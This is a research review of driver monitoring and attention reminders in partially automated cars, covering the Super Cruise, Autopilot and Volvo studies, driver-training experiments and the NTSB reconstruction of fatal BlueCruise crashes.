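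The largest body of data on ordinary drivers comes from Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, which monitors the driver's face with a camera. *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, covers 5,829 customers' cars over ten months and 2.8 million miles driven with Super Cruise on. Drivers received at least one reminder in 49% of the periods of use, which averaged less than seven miles. In 90% of cases, they responded before the car escalated to a take-over request.

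Drivers who failed to respond to a take-over request in time were still locked out of Super Cruise until they restarted the car. This happened after 2.1% of about 249,000 requests, which is about 5,200 lockouts, or one every 540 miles. The Autopilot study had one every 760 miles. These rates don't suggest that cameras make lockouts rare, but they aren't strictly comparable. Super Cruise also issues take-over requests for reasons unrelated to attention, and one driver caused most of the Autopilot lockouts.

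LeBlanc and colleagues pooled all ten months of data and reported reminders rather than glances, so their results don't show whether owners changed where they looked. The best evidence on how drivers adapt to a camera comes from a study of a preproduction Level 2 system with driver monitoring, *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (Llaneras, Glaser and colleagues, 2025). Over 14 months, 27 drivers covered 354,768 miles with the system on. That is about 13,000 miles each, compared with fewer than 900 in the Autopilot study. The drivers responded quickly to reminders and take-over requests, and the researchers found no evidence of habituation.

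This is good evidence against the first way of getting used to a reminder but much weaker evidence against the second, because a driver can respond to every alert immediately and still look away as soon as it stops. The Autopilot drivers also responded no more slowly in week 4, but they had their hands off the wheel more.

Pnina Gershon, a coauthor of both month-long studies, calls such habits "check behaviors" in the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026). Drivers glance at the road or touch the wheel just enough to meet the monitor's requirements, and BlueCruise's timer made this easy.

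Surveys also suggest that a camera doesn't keep everyone's eyes on the road. *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users* surveyed about 200 regular users each of Super Cruise, Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Users of Super Cruise and Autopilot were especially likely to report taking their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road more than when driving unassisted. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so for its users only looking away is misuse.

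Drivers monitored by cameras keep looking when they have a clear reason to. Llaneras, Glaser and Glaser (2024), in *Do Drivers Pay Attention during Highway-Based Automated Lane Changes*, lent Super Cruise cars to 12 people for ten days each. The drivers checked the mirrors or looked over their shoulders before or during nearly every automated lane change, about as much as when they changed lanes themselves, and they kept doing so as they gained experience. However, a lane change is a brief, obvious moment of risk, and most of a highway trip has no such moments.

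### What a fair test would need

None of these studies randomly assigned ordinary drivers to different kinds of reminder. Comparing owners of different cars can't replace random assignment, because Cadillac buyers may drive differently from Tesla buyers. Comparing miles with the automation on and off has a similar problem, because drivers choose when to use it. In the Super Cruise data, drivers were about twice as likely to use the system in free-flowing traffic as in traffic that flowed freely only half the time.

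Software updates complicated the Volvo study, but they could also allow a fair test. A carmaker could send one version of its reminders to a random half of its cars and another version to the rest. To compare cameras with wheel sensors, it could use cars that have both and vary which one triggers the reminder. Researchers would follow the cars for at least several months, because it is unclear whether the Autopilot drivers had settled into stable habits by week 4. They should count all the driving in each group, with the automation on or off, since annoying reminders might lead people to use the automation less.

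Studies should measure crashes or near-crashes, because reminders can become shorter and escalate less often even while drivers look away more. There is still little evidence on crashes. In *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System*, Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues tried to estimate Super Cruise's effect on lane-departure and rear-end crashes but had only limited data. LeBlanc and colleagues recorded no crash severe enough to trigger an automatic emergency notification in 2.8 million miles, but at 95% confidence, the true rate of such crashes could still be as high as one in about 940,000 miles.

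Suppose serious crashes happen once per million miles with one kind of reminder and half as often with a better one. By a rough calculation, the test would need about 65 crashes in total to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which would take about 87 million miles of driving with the automation on. If drivers used the automation as much as the owners in the LeBlanc study used Super Cruise, 150,000 cars would take a year to cover that distance.

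Carmakers have enough cars to do this. GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* reports that nearly 750,000 cars on the road have Super Cruise, and Mixon's *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge* (2026) puts the number with BlueCruise at 1.22 million. If near-crashes were ten times as common as serious crashes, a test that counted them would need only about 15,000 cars. Researchers would have to define a near-crash carefully, though. LeBlanc and colleagues found that hard braking was 37% less frequent in typical traffic with Super Cruise on, but the car does much of the braking itself, so less hard braking doesn't mean that the driver was watching.

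## Once drivers' eyes are back on the road, do they avoid the hazard?

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which researchers at Volvo had 106 drivers supervise a car that drove almost faultlessly. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a parked car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but in the two experiments with a reported crash count, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

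### Half an hour of faultless driving

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes those two experiments in detail. The participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a rural test road near Gothenburg and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The automation was really a person hidden in the middle of the back seat with a second steering wheel and pedals. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) explains that researchers use this method, known as Wizard of Oz, because they can't buy a car that drives so reliably.

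Before the drive, participants learned that they had to supervise the car constantly and that it might not handle some things, such as objects in the lane. They knew they could steer or brake at any time. A test leader watched each driver on video and triggered a reminder after long or repeated glances away from the road. The first reminder was a message on the instrument panel. If the driver ignored it, a stronger one added, for example, a sound or a red icon. Thirty of the 76 drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. They got a message after 5 seconds with their hands off and a sound after 10.

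Drivers could first see the object as they came over a crest, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. Three seconds later, the car in front blocked their view. That car swerved away when the object was about 3 seconds, or 60 meters, ahead, making it visible again. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

### What the drivers did in the last seconds

Pipkorn and colleagues used the video to time each driver's first sign of surprise, such as a change of expression or a stretch of the neck, and then when the driver moved their hands to the wheel, steered and braked.

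| | Crashed (21 drivers) | Avoided the object (55 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the road 12 to 13.5 seconds before the object | about 70% | about 86% |
| Had a hand on the wheel before reaching it | 67% | 100% |
| Started to steer before reaching it | 52% | 100% |
| Braked | 0% | 11% |

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, so nearly all looked in time, but drivers still mishandled 28% of the hazards (95% confidence interval 19% to 39%). Of the 21 drivers who crashed, seven never put a hand on the wheel and ten never began to steer.

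Most drivers seem to have noticed the object, unlike people who miss the gorilla in the ball-game video. Half had shown surprise by about 7.5 seconds before they reached it, soon after their first glimpse. The drivers who crashed generally showed surprise later than the others, so slow noticing may have contributed. But although drivers reacted to the parked car about two seconds sooner than to the smaller garbage bag, they began to steer at about the same time for both and crashed about as often. Of the 30 drivers who encountered the car, 8 hit it (27%), and of the 46 who encountered the bag, 13 hit it (28%).

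### Waiting for the car to act

When asked after the drive, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to deal with the object, although they had been told that it might not. About three-quarters of them said they had realized too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch.

Drivers who have just hit something have a motive to blame the car, so they may have overstated what they had expected it to do. However, their behavior fits their answers. Seven watched the garbage bag approach without putting a hand on the wheel, as people might if they thought the car would avoid it, though some may have thought a bag harmless to hit. All eight drivers who hit the parked car had a hand on the wheel by the time they hit it, and seven had begun to steer, but too late.

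The drivers also rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the object. Forty-six reported high trust, 26 low trust and four in between. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, so that group's crash rate was 46%. None of the low-trust drivers crashed, but with only 26 of them, their true crash rate could be as high as 11%.

The trust ratings have the same weakness as the interviews, because drivers gave them after they knew whether they had crashed. Someone who steered around the bag may conclude that they never trusted the car much, so Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not proof of a cause. Twenty-five high-trust drivers still avoided the object, and they put their hands on the wheel and steered at about the same times as the low-trust drivers.

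Pipkorn and colleagues suggest how trust could delay a driver's response. Drivers normally act when an approaching object grows in their view faster than they expect, and a driver who expects the car to brake will accept more growth before acting. In a simulator study they cite, drivers whose adaptive cruise control had failed without alerting them braked later for a slowing car than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic.

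The timing of the steering shows how large this difference may have been. If an object of width w is t seconds away and the car travels at a steady speed v, the angle it fills is roughly w/(vt), and that angle grows at a rate of

w / (vt²).

The median low-trust driver began to steer 1.91 seconds before reaching the object, and the median high-trust driver 1.10 seconds before. By then the object was growing (1.91/1.10)² ≈ 3 times as fast in the driver's view. The theory fits this delay, but Pipkorn and colleagues applied it after seeing the results. It also doesn't explain why nearly half of the high-trust drivers waited too long, unless these drivers and the other high-trust drivers differed in what they expected or in how closely they had been following the road.

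### Holding the wheel made no clear difference

Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to (26%). In the second of the two experiments, which had 30 drivers in each group, those who had to hold the wheel also steered no sooner than the others. The groups were too small to show whether the requirement affects crashes, because the data are compatible with a crash rate anywhere from 17 percentage points lower to 25 points higher among drivers who had to hold the wheel.

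Other experiments have found that having hands on the wheel helps. In the Delft simulator, supervisors with one hand on the wheel were much more likely to respond to the fallen tree. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent study in which drivers reacted faster to silent automation failures with their hands on the wheel than off it.

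Pipkorn and colleagues think that whether holding the wheel helps may depend on the type of failure. If the automation suddenly steers the wrong way, a driver holding the wheel can feel it turn and may correct it by reflex, but can't feel a bag on the road. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the Delft result, because drivers couldn't feel the tree through the wheel either. If holding the wheel helped the Delft drivers by making it clearer that they were allowed to steer, it would have helped the Volvo drivers less, because they already knew this from their instructions.

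Resting a hand on the wheel may also not involve the driver enough. In the thesis, Pipkorn suggests that when a driver seems disengaged, the car should require more of them step by step. They would first have to rest their hands on the wheel, then resist the force the system applies, and finally steer. This is still only a proposal, and many drivers would presumably dislike it because they paid for a system that steers for them.

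### Warning signs in the previous half hour

Where drivers looked in the last two seconds could not separate those who crashed from those who didn't, because nearly everyone was looking ahead. Where they had looked during the previous half hour was more informative. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analyzed the whole drive for 54 of the participants and found three patterns that were more common among drivers who crashed:

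- They spent little time looking at the road ahead.
- They kept their gaze fixed narrowly on the center of the road.
- They took a long time to look up after a reminder.

The first was the most common and applied to 70% of those who crashed. An algorithm that combined all three was very accurate at identifying the drivers who crashed.

This partly restores gaze as a useful measure. A camera in the car could pick up all three signs long before any hazard appears. The second sign also means a system should not simply reward drivers for looking ahead, since daydreaming drivers tend to do that too. The third is easy to measure in any car that already gives reminders and tracks the driver's eyes.

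However, an algorithm usually performs better on the drivers used to develop it than on new ones. If these 54 participants crashed at the same rate as the whole group, Tivesten and colleagues had data on only about 15 crashes. Carmakers would need to test the algorithm on many more drivers before letting it restrict anyone's use of the automation.

The warning signs also don't show that looking away caused the crashes. People who trust the car may both look away more and wait longer for it to act. If so, forcing them to look at the road would remove the warning sign, but they would wait just as long. A good predictor can still be useful if the car does something other than ask the driver to look. Tivesten and colleagues suggest that the car could reduce its help or switch the automation off, which would put the driver back in charge of steering.

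### Would the drivers have crashed anyway?

The Volvo experiments can't show whether reminders prevent crashes. All 76 drivers were subject to reminders, so there is no crash rate without reminders to compare with the 28%.

Reminders may well have prevented some crashes. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, note that drivers in the Volvo project who got no reminders looked away for up to 40 seconds at a time. A driver who is looking at a phone when the car ahead swerves has even less chance of avoiding the hazard than one who is watching and waiting. But the 28% shows that a system can successfully direct people's eyes and still leave a serious risk.

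These drivers also never encountered the object while driving manually. In the nearest comparison, from Pipkorn's 2022 thesis, no drivers crashed when they encountered the same event after half an hour with adaptive cruise control, which controls the speed but leaves the steering to the driver. Drivers who were already steering could therefore avoid the object, so it is unlikely that the 21 drivers crashed just because three seconds was too short. However, the drivers in the comparison were different people in a separate experiment, and adaptive cruise control is not fully manual driving.

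An experiment in *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) did include manual driving, but with a different hazard, a simulated road-work zone marked with cones. Seventeen drivers went through it three times, once after driving manually and twice after automated driving that ended with a take-over request. None of them hit a cone in any condition.

The exact crash rate may not apply to ordinary roads. The participants all worked for Volvo, though not on automated driving, and may have trusted a Volvo to stop more than most people would. The only traffic was the car ahead, and the parked car was inflatable. Some drivers may also have counted on the person in the back seat to step in. On the other hand, the drivers knew researchers were watching, and they had used the automation for only 30 minutes. Owners who have used it safely for a year could trust it more.

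### Telling drivers to drive instead of to look

Pipkorn's thesis also describes drivers who got a take-over request before the same event. Their car drove itself for 30 minutes without needing supervision, so they could do other things. It then told them to take over either 18 or 9 seconds before they would reach the object, in both cases before the car ahead swerved. All the drivers avoided the object.

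So people who had been free to ignore the road did better than people who had been told to watch it. Pipkorn attributes this to the drivers knowing, once they had switched the automation off, that they had to deal with whatever came next. A driver who gets an attention reminder can fully comply by looking at the road and still expect the car to brake, because the car remains in control.

The two results come from separate experiments, and the request also helped by warning drivers that something might be coming. Those who got it 18 seconds ahead generally braked earlier than the others, even before the object was revealed. The researchers could also time the request because they knew where the object was, whereas a Level 2 car that fails to detect a garbage bag can at most remind the driver to look.

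Take-over requests don't immediately bring drivers' eyes to the road, either. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten studied 30 people who each received four requests while riding in a Wizard of Oz car on public roads in Gothenburg. Each request was a tone and a message on the instrument panel, with a bar that shrank over six seconds.

| Period | Median share of time looking at the road |
|---|---|
| Automated driving before the request | 41% |
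| First 6 seconds after the request | 34% |
| 15 to 30 seconds after the request | 71% |
| The same roads, driven by hand | 71% |

One second after the request, only 8% of the drivers' gaze was on the road, because most drivers were reading the panel. According to the thesis, about 5% switched off the automation without first looking ahead. A spoken message or a display nearer the line of sight might reduce this problem.

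Drivers apparently take about 15 seconds to return to their normal way of watching the road, but the drivers on the test track who had only nine seconds still avoided the object. For a single obstacle straight ahead on an empty road, knowing they had to act seems to have mattered more than fully restored attention. This might not hold for a cyclist approaching from the side, whom a driver looking only ahead could miss.

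### Drivers who knew that the car would not react

If drivers crash because they expect the car to respond to hazards, an obvious solution is to give them a car they know never will. Lee and colleagues tested something close to this in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Forty-eight people drove through a town at 30 mph, by hand and with hands-off Level 2 automation, in daylight and after dark. The automation maintained the car's speed and kept it in its lane, but the researchers told participants that it could not detect or respond to any hazard.

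Each drive included six events. In three, a pedestrian or an oncoming car moved into the driver's path, and the driver had to act within 2 to 4 seconds. In the other three, the pedestrian or car stopped in time. When driving by hand, most people responded before the situation became dangerous, for example before a pedestrian stepped into the road. With the automation on, they tended to respond only once it was dangerous.

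These drivers had no reason to expect the car to brake, so misplaced trust is probably not the whole explanation for late responses. A driver who is already working the pedals can easily slow down a little for a pedestrian near the curb. With the automation on, the driver has to switch it off to do this, so they may wait until they are sure they need to slow down.

The instructions probably strengthened this effect. Lee and colleagues asked participants to keep the automation on as much as possible, and it switched itself back on ten seconds after they took over if they hadn't already reactivated it. People following these instructions would naturally avoid interrupting the automation for a pedestrian who might stop. Owners aren't given this instruction, but they have a similar incentive if braking cancels the automation and they have to switch it back on. Designers could reduce that incentive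 by letting drivers slow down a little without cancelling the automation.

### Do reminders help drivers catch a failure?

To test whether reminders themselves improve detection, researchers have to give them to only some drivers and then make the automation fail. Vasquez (2015) analyzed such an experiment, run for NHTSA, in *The Effects of a Driver Monitoring System on Drivers’ Trust, Satisfaction*. Fifty-six people used a prototype Level 2 system on a test track for three one-hour sessions while doing email, navigation and web tasks on a tablet. One group received an attention reminder after looking away for two seconds, another after seven seconds, and a third received none. The reminders began with a yellow light. If the driver kept looking away, the car added a vibration and then a sound.

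In one session, the experimenter secretly made the car drift out of its lane over about three seconds. The reminders stopped during the drift, so the experiment tested whether earlier reminders had changed the drivers' habits.

| | No reminders | After 2 seconds | After 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked forward during the drift | 41% | 44% | 80% |
| Took hold of the wheel | 35% | 44% | 70% |
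| Car left the lane | 100% | 88% | 85% |
| Average reminders before the drift | 0 | 76 | 20 |
| Average false reminders before the drift | 0 | 36 | 8 |
| Trust in the automation, out of 7 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

Drivers who got the seven-second reminders were about twice as likely to look forward as those who got none. Vasquez describes them as more than five times as likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when the event is common. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.3 to 25. Vasquez reports that 44% of the two-second group looked forward, but the regression equation and significance test in the thesis both fit a figure of 56%. This discrepancy doesn't affect the result for the seven-second group.

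The groups did not differ significantly in how many drivers took the wheel or how many cars left the lane. With about 20 people per group, that doesn't rule out a real benefit, and the rise from 35% to 70% in drivers taking the wheel is large enough to be worth testing again. But even in the best group, 85% of the cars left the lane, and most of those drivers looked up and took the wheel too late to prevent it.

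If everyone who took the wheel had also looked up, then about 86% of the drivers who looked up in the group without reminders took the wheel, as did 88% of those who looked up in the seven-second group. Drivers who see their car leaving its lane can tell at once that the automation is failing, so they have little reason to wait for it to act. With an object ahead, as in the Volvo failure, a driver can believe until the last second that the car is about to brake. For lane departures, the main problem may be getting drivers to look up early enough.

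Surprisingly, the stricter two-second limit on looking away did not produce better monitoring once the reminders stopped. If drivers had formed a habit of looking up every two seconds, nearly all of them would have looked forward during a three-second drift, but only about half did. They may have learned to ignore the reminders, nearly half of which were false. Or they may have come to rely on the reminders and kept looking at the tablet without them.

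Both kinds of reminder also lowered trust in the automation to about the same level, but only one of the two groups with reminders clearly looked up more. In the Volvo experiments, only high-trust drivers crashed, and 46 of the 76 drivers still reported high trust after half an hour in a car with reminders. Reminders probably can't be relied on to correct what drivers expect of the automation.

The early closed-course test of penalties by Llaneras, Cannon and Green also included an unannounced lane drift. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, more drivers handled the drift successfully when those who ignored reminders had to put their hands on the wheel. This supports adding a consequence to reminders, but it doesn't show what reminders achieve alone.

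There is some evidence that reminders make drivers more likely to look up during a lane drift, and weaker evidence that reminders make drivers more likely to correct the drift. None of these experiments gave reminders to a random half of the drivers and then put an object in the road. If reminders cut the crash rate in the Volvo event from 45% to 28%, such an experiment would need about 125 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

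## Does teaching drivers add anything to a system that watches them?

An attention reminder can get drivers to look at the road, but they don't learn from it what to look for or who has to brake. Most of the Volvo drivers who crashed were looking at the object they hit and expecting the car to avoid it. Teaching might correct that expectation if drivers accept and remember what they are taught.

Limitation-focused training lists situations the automation may not handle. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) drew eight such situations, including motorcycles, faded lane markings and lanes closed off with cones, from carmakers' manuals and earlier research. A full list would be much longer, and software updates can change it. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*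 (DeGuzman, 2023) cites evidence that drivers forget limits they never encounter.

DeGuzman's alternative, responsibility-focused training, stresses that the driver is responsible for whatever the car does and gives only a couple of examples. In an online comparison, the two kinds of video lowered people's trust in the automation by about the same amount in scenes where the driver would have to take over. The limitations video also put some newcomers off using the automation at all. After watching one of the videos, 15% of participants said they would be more likely to do other things while the automation was on. Some meant only things they could do without looking, but a few experienced users meant texting.

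### Forty drivers with an attention monitor

DeGuzman then tested both approaches in a driving simulator with 40 people. Thirteen watched an eight-minute video about limitations, 13 watched one of the same length about responsibility, and 14 watched neither. All drove with adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and an attention monitor. A red icon appeared after they looked away from the road for three seconds, and beeps followed after four. Looking back for 0.16 seconds reset the timer.

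The drivers could also search a list of phrases on a tablet, which is similar to finding a song, and expected a bonus for doing this and driving well. Each person encountered eight events over four short drives. Another vehicle cut in during four of them, which both videos had covered, and traffic ahead braked in the other four, which neither video had covered. The car could slow down enough by itself in half of the events, but the driver had to act in the rest. Each event had early signs, such as a car catching up with a slow truck in the next lane.

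| Responsibility video compared with | Monitor alone | Monitor and limitations video |
|---|---|---|
| Looks of 3 s or more at the tablet, before early signs | 75% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Looks of 3 s or more at the tablet, after early signs | 84% fewer | No significant difference |
| Share of time looking at the early signs | No significant difference | Higher |
| When drivers took over, according to the thesis | Earlier | Earlier |
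| Smallest gap to the vehicle ahead | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Teaching responsibility therefore changed people's visual behavior even though they were already being monitored. The size of the change is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 75% reduction runs from 35% to 90%. The limitations video had no benefit over the monitor alone on any of these measures.

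Looks that set off the monitor became rarer, but before the early signs appeared, the groups did not differ significantly in their total time looking at the tablet or in their number of looks of two seconds or more. The responsibility video may have taught people to keep each look short enough to avoid an alert, without making them watch the road more. People who had seen it looked at the early signs more than people who had seen the limitations video, which suggests that they learned something about where to look, but not significantly more than people who had seen no video.

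The evidence that they responded sooner is weaker. In the published version, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), DeGuzman and Donmez report that people with no training also took over faster than those who had seen the limitations video, and no longer list an advantage for the responsibility video over the monitor alone. Even in the thesis, people who had seen the responsibility video were no more likely to take over and did not keep a larger gap. There were only 16 collisions, too few to compare between groups.

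Training had a significant overall effect on four of the thesis's 21 measures of looking and driving, where chance alone would produce about one. The videos therefore probably had some effect, though any single result could be due to chance. The monitor missed an average of 39% of the looks that should have triggered the icon, so training might have added less to a more accurate monitor.

The responsibility video also helped when another vehicle cut in. Once the early signs appeared, people who had seen it spent less time looking at the tablet than people who had seen no video. They were also more likely to act or get ready to act before the event was certain, for example by moving a foot toward the brake. The limitations video covered the same event without this effect, so knowing about a limit may help mainly when drivers also understand that dealing with it is their job. But the responsibility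 video showed moving scenes while the limitations video showed still pictures, so it may just have held people's attention better.

### Briefings and practice

A more recent experiment in Japan compared three briefings for 55 people who had never used partial automation. The first gave only basic instructions, the second explained how the system senses the road, and the third emphasized the system's limits. After 15 minutes of automated driving, the car ahead braked too hard for the automation to handle, and the system sounded a take-over request.

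Trust rose during the session in all three groups, and the briefings didn't significantly affect it. The briefings also didn't change how people scanned the road and mirrors, though people who had learned how the system works looked more at its status display. That group responded to the request in a median of 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.8 for the group that had learned the system's limits. At 80 km/h, the difference is about 14 meters of travel. Neither group differed significantly from people with basic instructions, who took 2.7 seconds.

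The limits briefing had warned about rain and fog, but the emergency was a braking car, so people may have been waiting for bad weather before they worried. DeGuzman's results don't support this explanation, however, because people who had seen the limitations video were not especially faster to respond in the events it covered.

In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues added practice in moving attention from another activity back to driving. They divided 48 new drivers into three equal groups. The first learned only how to operate the system. The second also learned about its limits, distraction and the driver's legal responsibility. The third had the same lessons as the second, then rehearsed taking over four times, with feedback on speed and accuracy. The car was at Level 3, so the drivers could do arithmetic or a memory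 task until a take-over request came 6 or 10 seconds before a hazard.

| Compared with basic instruction | Lessons | Lessons and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the road ahead before the request | 11 points higher | 13 points higher |
| Share of time looking at the task screen before the request | 15 points lower | 23 points lower |
| Time to take over | 0.85 s shorter | 0.82 s shorter |
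| Trust in the automation | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Practice didn't make people take over faster than lessons alone. It did lower their perceived workload, and they kept closer to the lane center than people with basic instruction. Wang and colleagues also credit practice with wider scanning, but much of the extra scanning may not have been useful, because compared with lessons alone, practice added 5.5 percentage points of time looking at the sky and roadsides and only 0.3 points looking at the mirrors.

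An earlier study of Level 3 driving tested training built around a checklist called CHAT, for "check, assess and takeover" (University of Nottingham, 2020). During the return to manual driving, 90% of the people with this training noticed a car following too closely, compared with 24% of those who had read an operating manual. But the training had told people to check their mirrors, which is where a tailgating car appears, so it may do less for a hazard that the checklist doesn't point to.

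In both Level 3 studies, the car alerted drivers when they had to act, but when a Level 2 system fails silently, drivers get no alert and have to recognize for themselves when to act.

None of the training in the simulator experiments by DeGuzman, the Japanese researchers or Wang and colleagues clearly changed drivers' trust. This is a concern, because all the Volvo drivers who crashed reported high trust. But a driver can trust the car to brake without believing that braking is the car's job, and so still feel obliged to be ready. A general question about trust wouldn't detect whether training had changed that belief.

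Better knowledge of a system doesn't guarantee better driving. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) found that training improved drivers' understanding of what their systems could do. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published the study, some types of training also led to faster responses or better steering, but not consistently, and there was no clear evidence of better decisions.

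### Would drivers take the training?

Participants in an experiment watch the video because a researcher asks them to, but owners mostly learn by trial and error. In one survey, fewer than half of early adopters had consulted the manual about their car's automation. In *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would use training that was already in the car.

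Sixty-one people with little or no experience of partial automation took part, supposedly to try out a new electric car. They drove a disguised Ford Mustang Mach-E for 107 miles and were asked to use its automation. All had a booklet on the passenger seat. Half could also watch a video while parked, and the other half could play six short spoken lessons, which the car offered at quiet points along the highway.

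| Training | People who reported using it |
|---|---|
| Spoken lessons while driving | 27 of 31 (87%) |
| Video while parked | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Booklet | 34 of 61 (56%) |

Of the 31 people offered the spoken lessons, 23 played all six. Reviewers judged that people paid full attention on 74% of the occasions when they played any lessons.

These figures are probably higher than they would be among owners. The participants were in an unfamiliar car, had instructions to use its automation and knew that cameras were recording them. The researchers had also mentioned the training materials to them before the drive. Owners who have already driven the car home from the dealer have less reason to attend to such materials.

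The benefit of even good training is limited by how many drivers use it. If 56% of drivers used some training and it cut their long looks away by 75%, the total would fall by 42%, assuming everyone looked away equally to begin with. The real reduction could be smaller, because drivers who feel sure of the automation may be the most likely both to skip the training and to look away. AAA (2022) reports that a small group of self-taught drivers wrongly believed their driving experience had made them experts.

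Experts consulted by Greatbatch and colleagues suggested that a carmaker could lock the automation until the driver completes the training. This would be difficult in a car that several people share, and it would ensure that the training played but not that the driver paid attention to it.

Training can also lead people to use the automation more. On the outward trip, people offered the spoken lessons used it 74% of the time, compared with 55% for those offered the video, though the difference was no longer significant on the return trip. In Zhang, Guo and colleagues' study, people who studied a short illustrated guide switched on their cruise control and lane keeping about 1.4 times as often as people who read manuals. The researchers count this as safer engagement, but using the systems more often doesn't show that anyone supervised the car better. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic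 Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025), Greatbatch and colleagues did not test whether their lessons worked.

### How long would the lesson last?

The simulator experiments tested people within hours of the training. DeGuzman's online study included a follow-up at least four weeks later. Participants' trust and their answers about when they would take over in situations shown in dashcam clips had not changed significantly since just after the training. But participants only said what they would do, and only three had encountered any of the limits they had learned about.

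The effect of training may fade as people drive with the automation. Safe-D's *Driver Training for Automated Vehicle Technology* reports that people's behavior and attitudes changed with time and experience using the automation, but their knowledge of it did not. Six months after training, owners might therefore still pass a quiz on the system but no longer watch the road as they were trained to.

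DeGuzman's simulator drives could hardly have revealed this. Events came about three minutes apart, and half of them required the driver to act. Before the measured drives, everyone had also experienced sudden braking that the automation couldn't handle, which was a small amount of failure-exposure training. These experiences repeatedly confirmed the message that the driver is responsible, whereas months of correct braking every day would suggest the opposite to a car's owner.

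A driver monitor could help here by prompting lessons. DeGuzman proposes continuing reminders of what drivers have learned, and the experts Greatbatch and colleagues consulted suggested offering a lesson soon after a driver has trouble with the system. After a trip with many long looks away from the road, a car with a camera could wait until the driver parks, then replay one of those moments and ask who would have had to brake. Researchers would need to test whether owners watched the replay, and whether those who did responded sooner to a failure months later.

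## What did the Ford BlueCruise crashes show about brief glances?

In DeGuzman's simulator, drivers could reset the attention monitor's timer by looking at the road for 0.16 seconds. Ford's BlueCruise had a similar rule on public highways. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It used the cars' records, including the camera's estimates of where the drivers were looking.

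The camera sat on the steering column. If the driver looked away from the windshield for five straight seconds, the car displayed a message and usually sounded a chime. If the driver was looking at the instrument panel, the chime came three seconds after the message. If the driver still didn't look up, the alerts became more urgent and the car eventually braked. But any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second timer.

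| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph |
| Alerts to look at the road | 29 s and 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Gaze in the last 5 s, according to the camera | On the road for 1 s | On the road throughout |
| Monitor's rating of the driver in the last 5 s | Attentive | Attentive |
| Braking or evasive steering by driver or car | None | None |

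### San Antonio

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a man was driving a Ford to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the center lane ahead. The road was straight and lit, with little traffic, and the Honda was visible from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it.

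The Ford alerted its driver twice in the last half minute before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. By the second alert, the Honda was already in view, about 270 meters ahead. He must have looked up, because the alerts did not escalate, but within three seconds he was looking at the screen again.

The table shows his last five seconds before the crash. The last column applies AttenD, the algorithm that adds up glances, on the generous assumption that its two-second buffer was full at the start.

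| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda | Driver looks at | For | AttenD buffer at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | 167 m | Screen | 1.4 s | 2.0 s |
| 3.6 s | 120 m | Road | 0.4 s | 0.6 s |
| 3.2 s | 107 m | Screen | 1.6 s | 0.9 s |
| 1.6 s | 53 m | Road | 0.4 s | Empty |
| 1.2 s | 40 m | Screen | 1.0 s | 0.3 s |
| 0.2 s | 7 m | Road | 0.2 s | Empty |

The camera took a reading every 0.2 seconds, so the times are approximate. Ford's five-second timer was never close to running out during this period. A two-second limit on single glances would not have triggered an alert either, because each glance at the screen was shorter than that.

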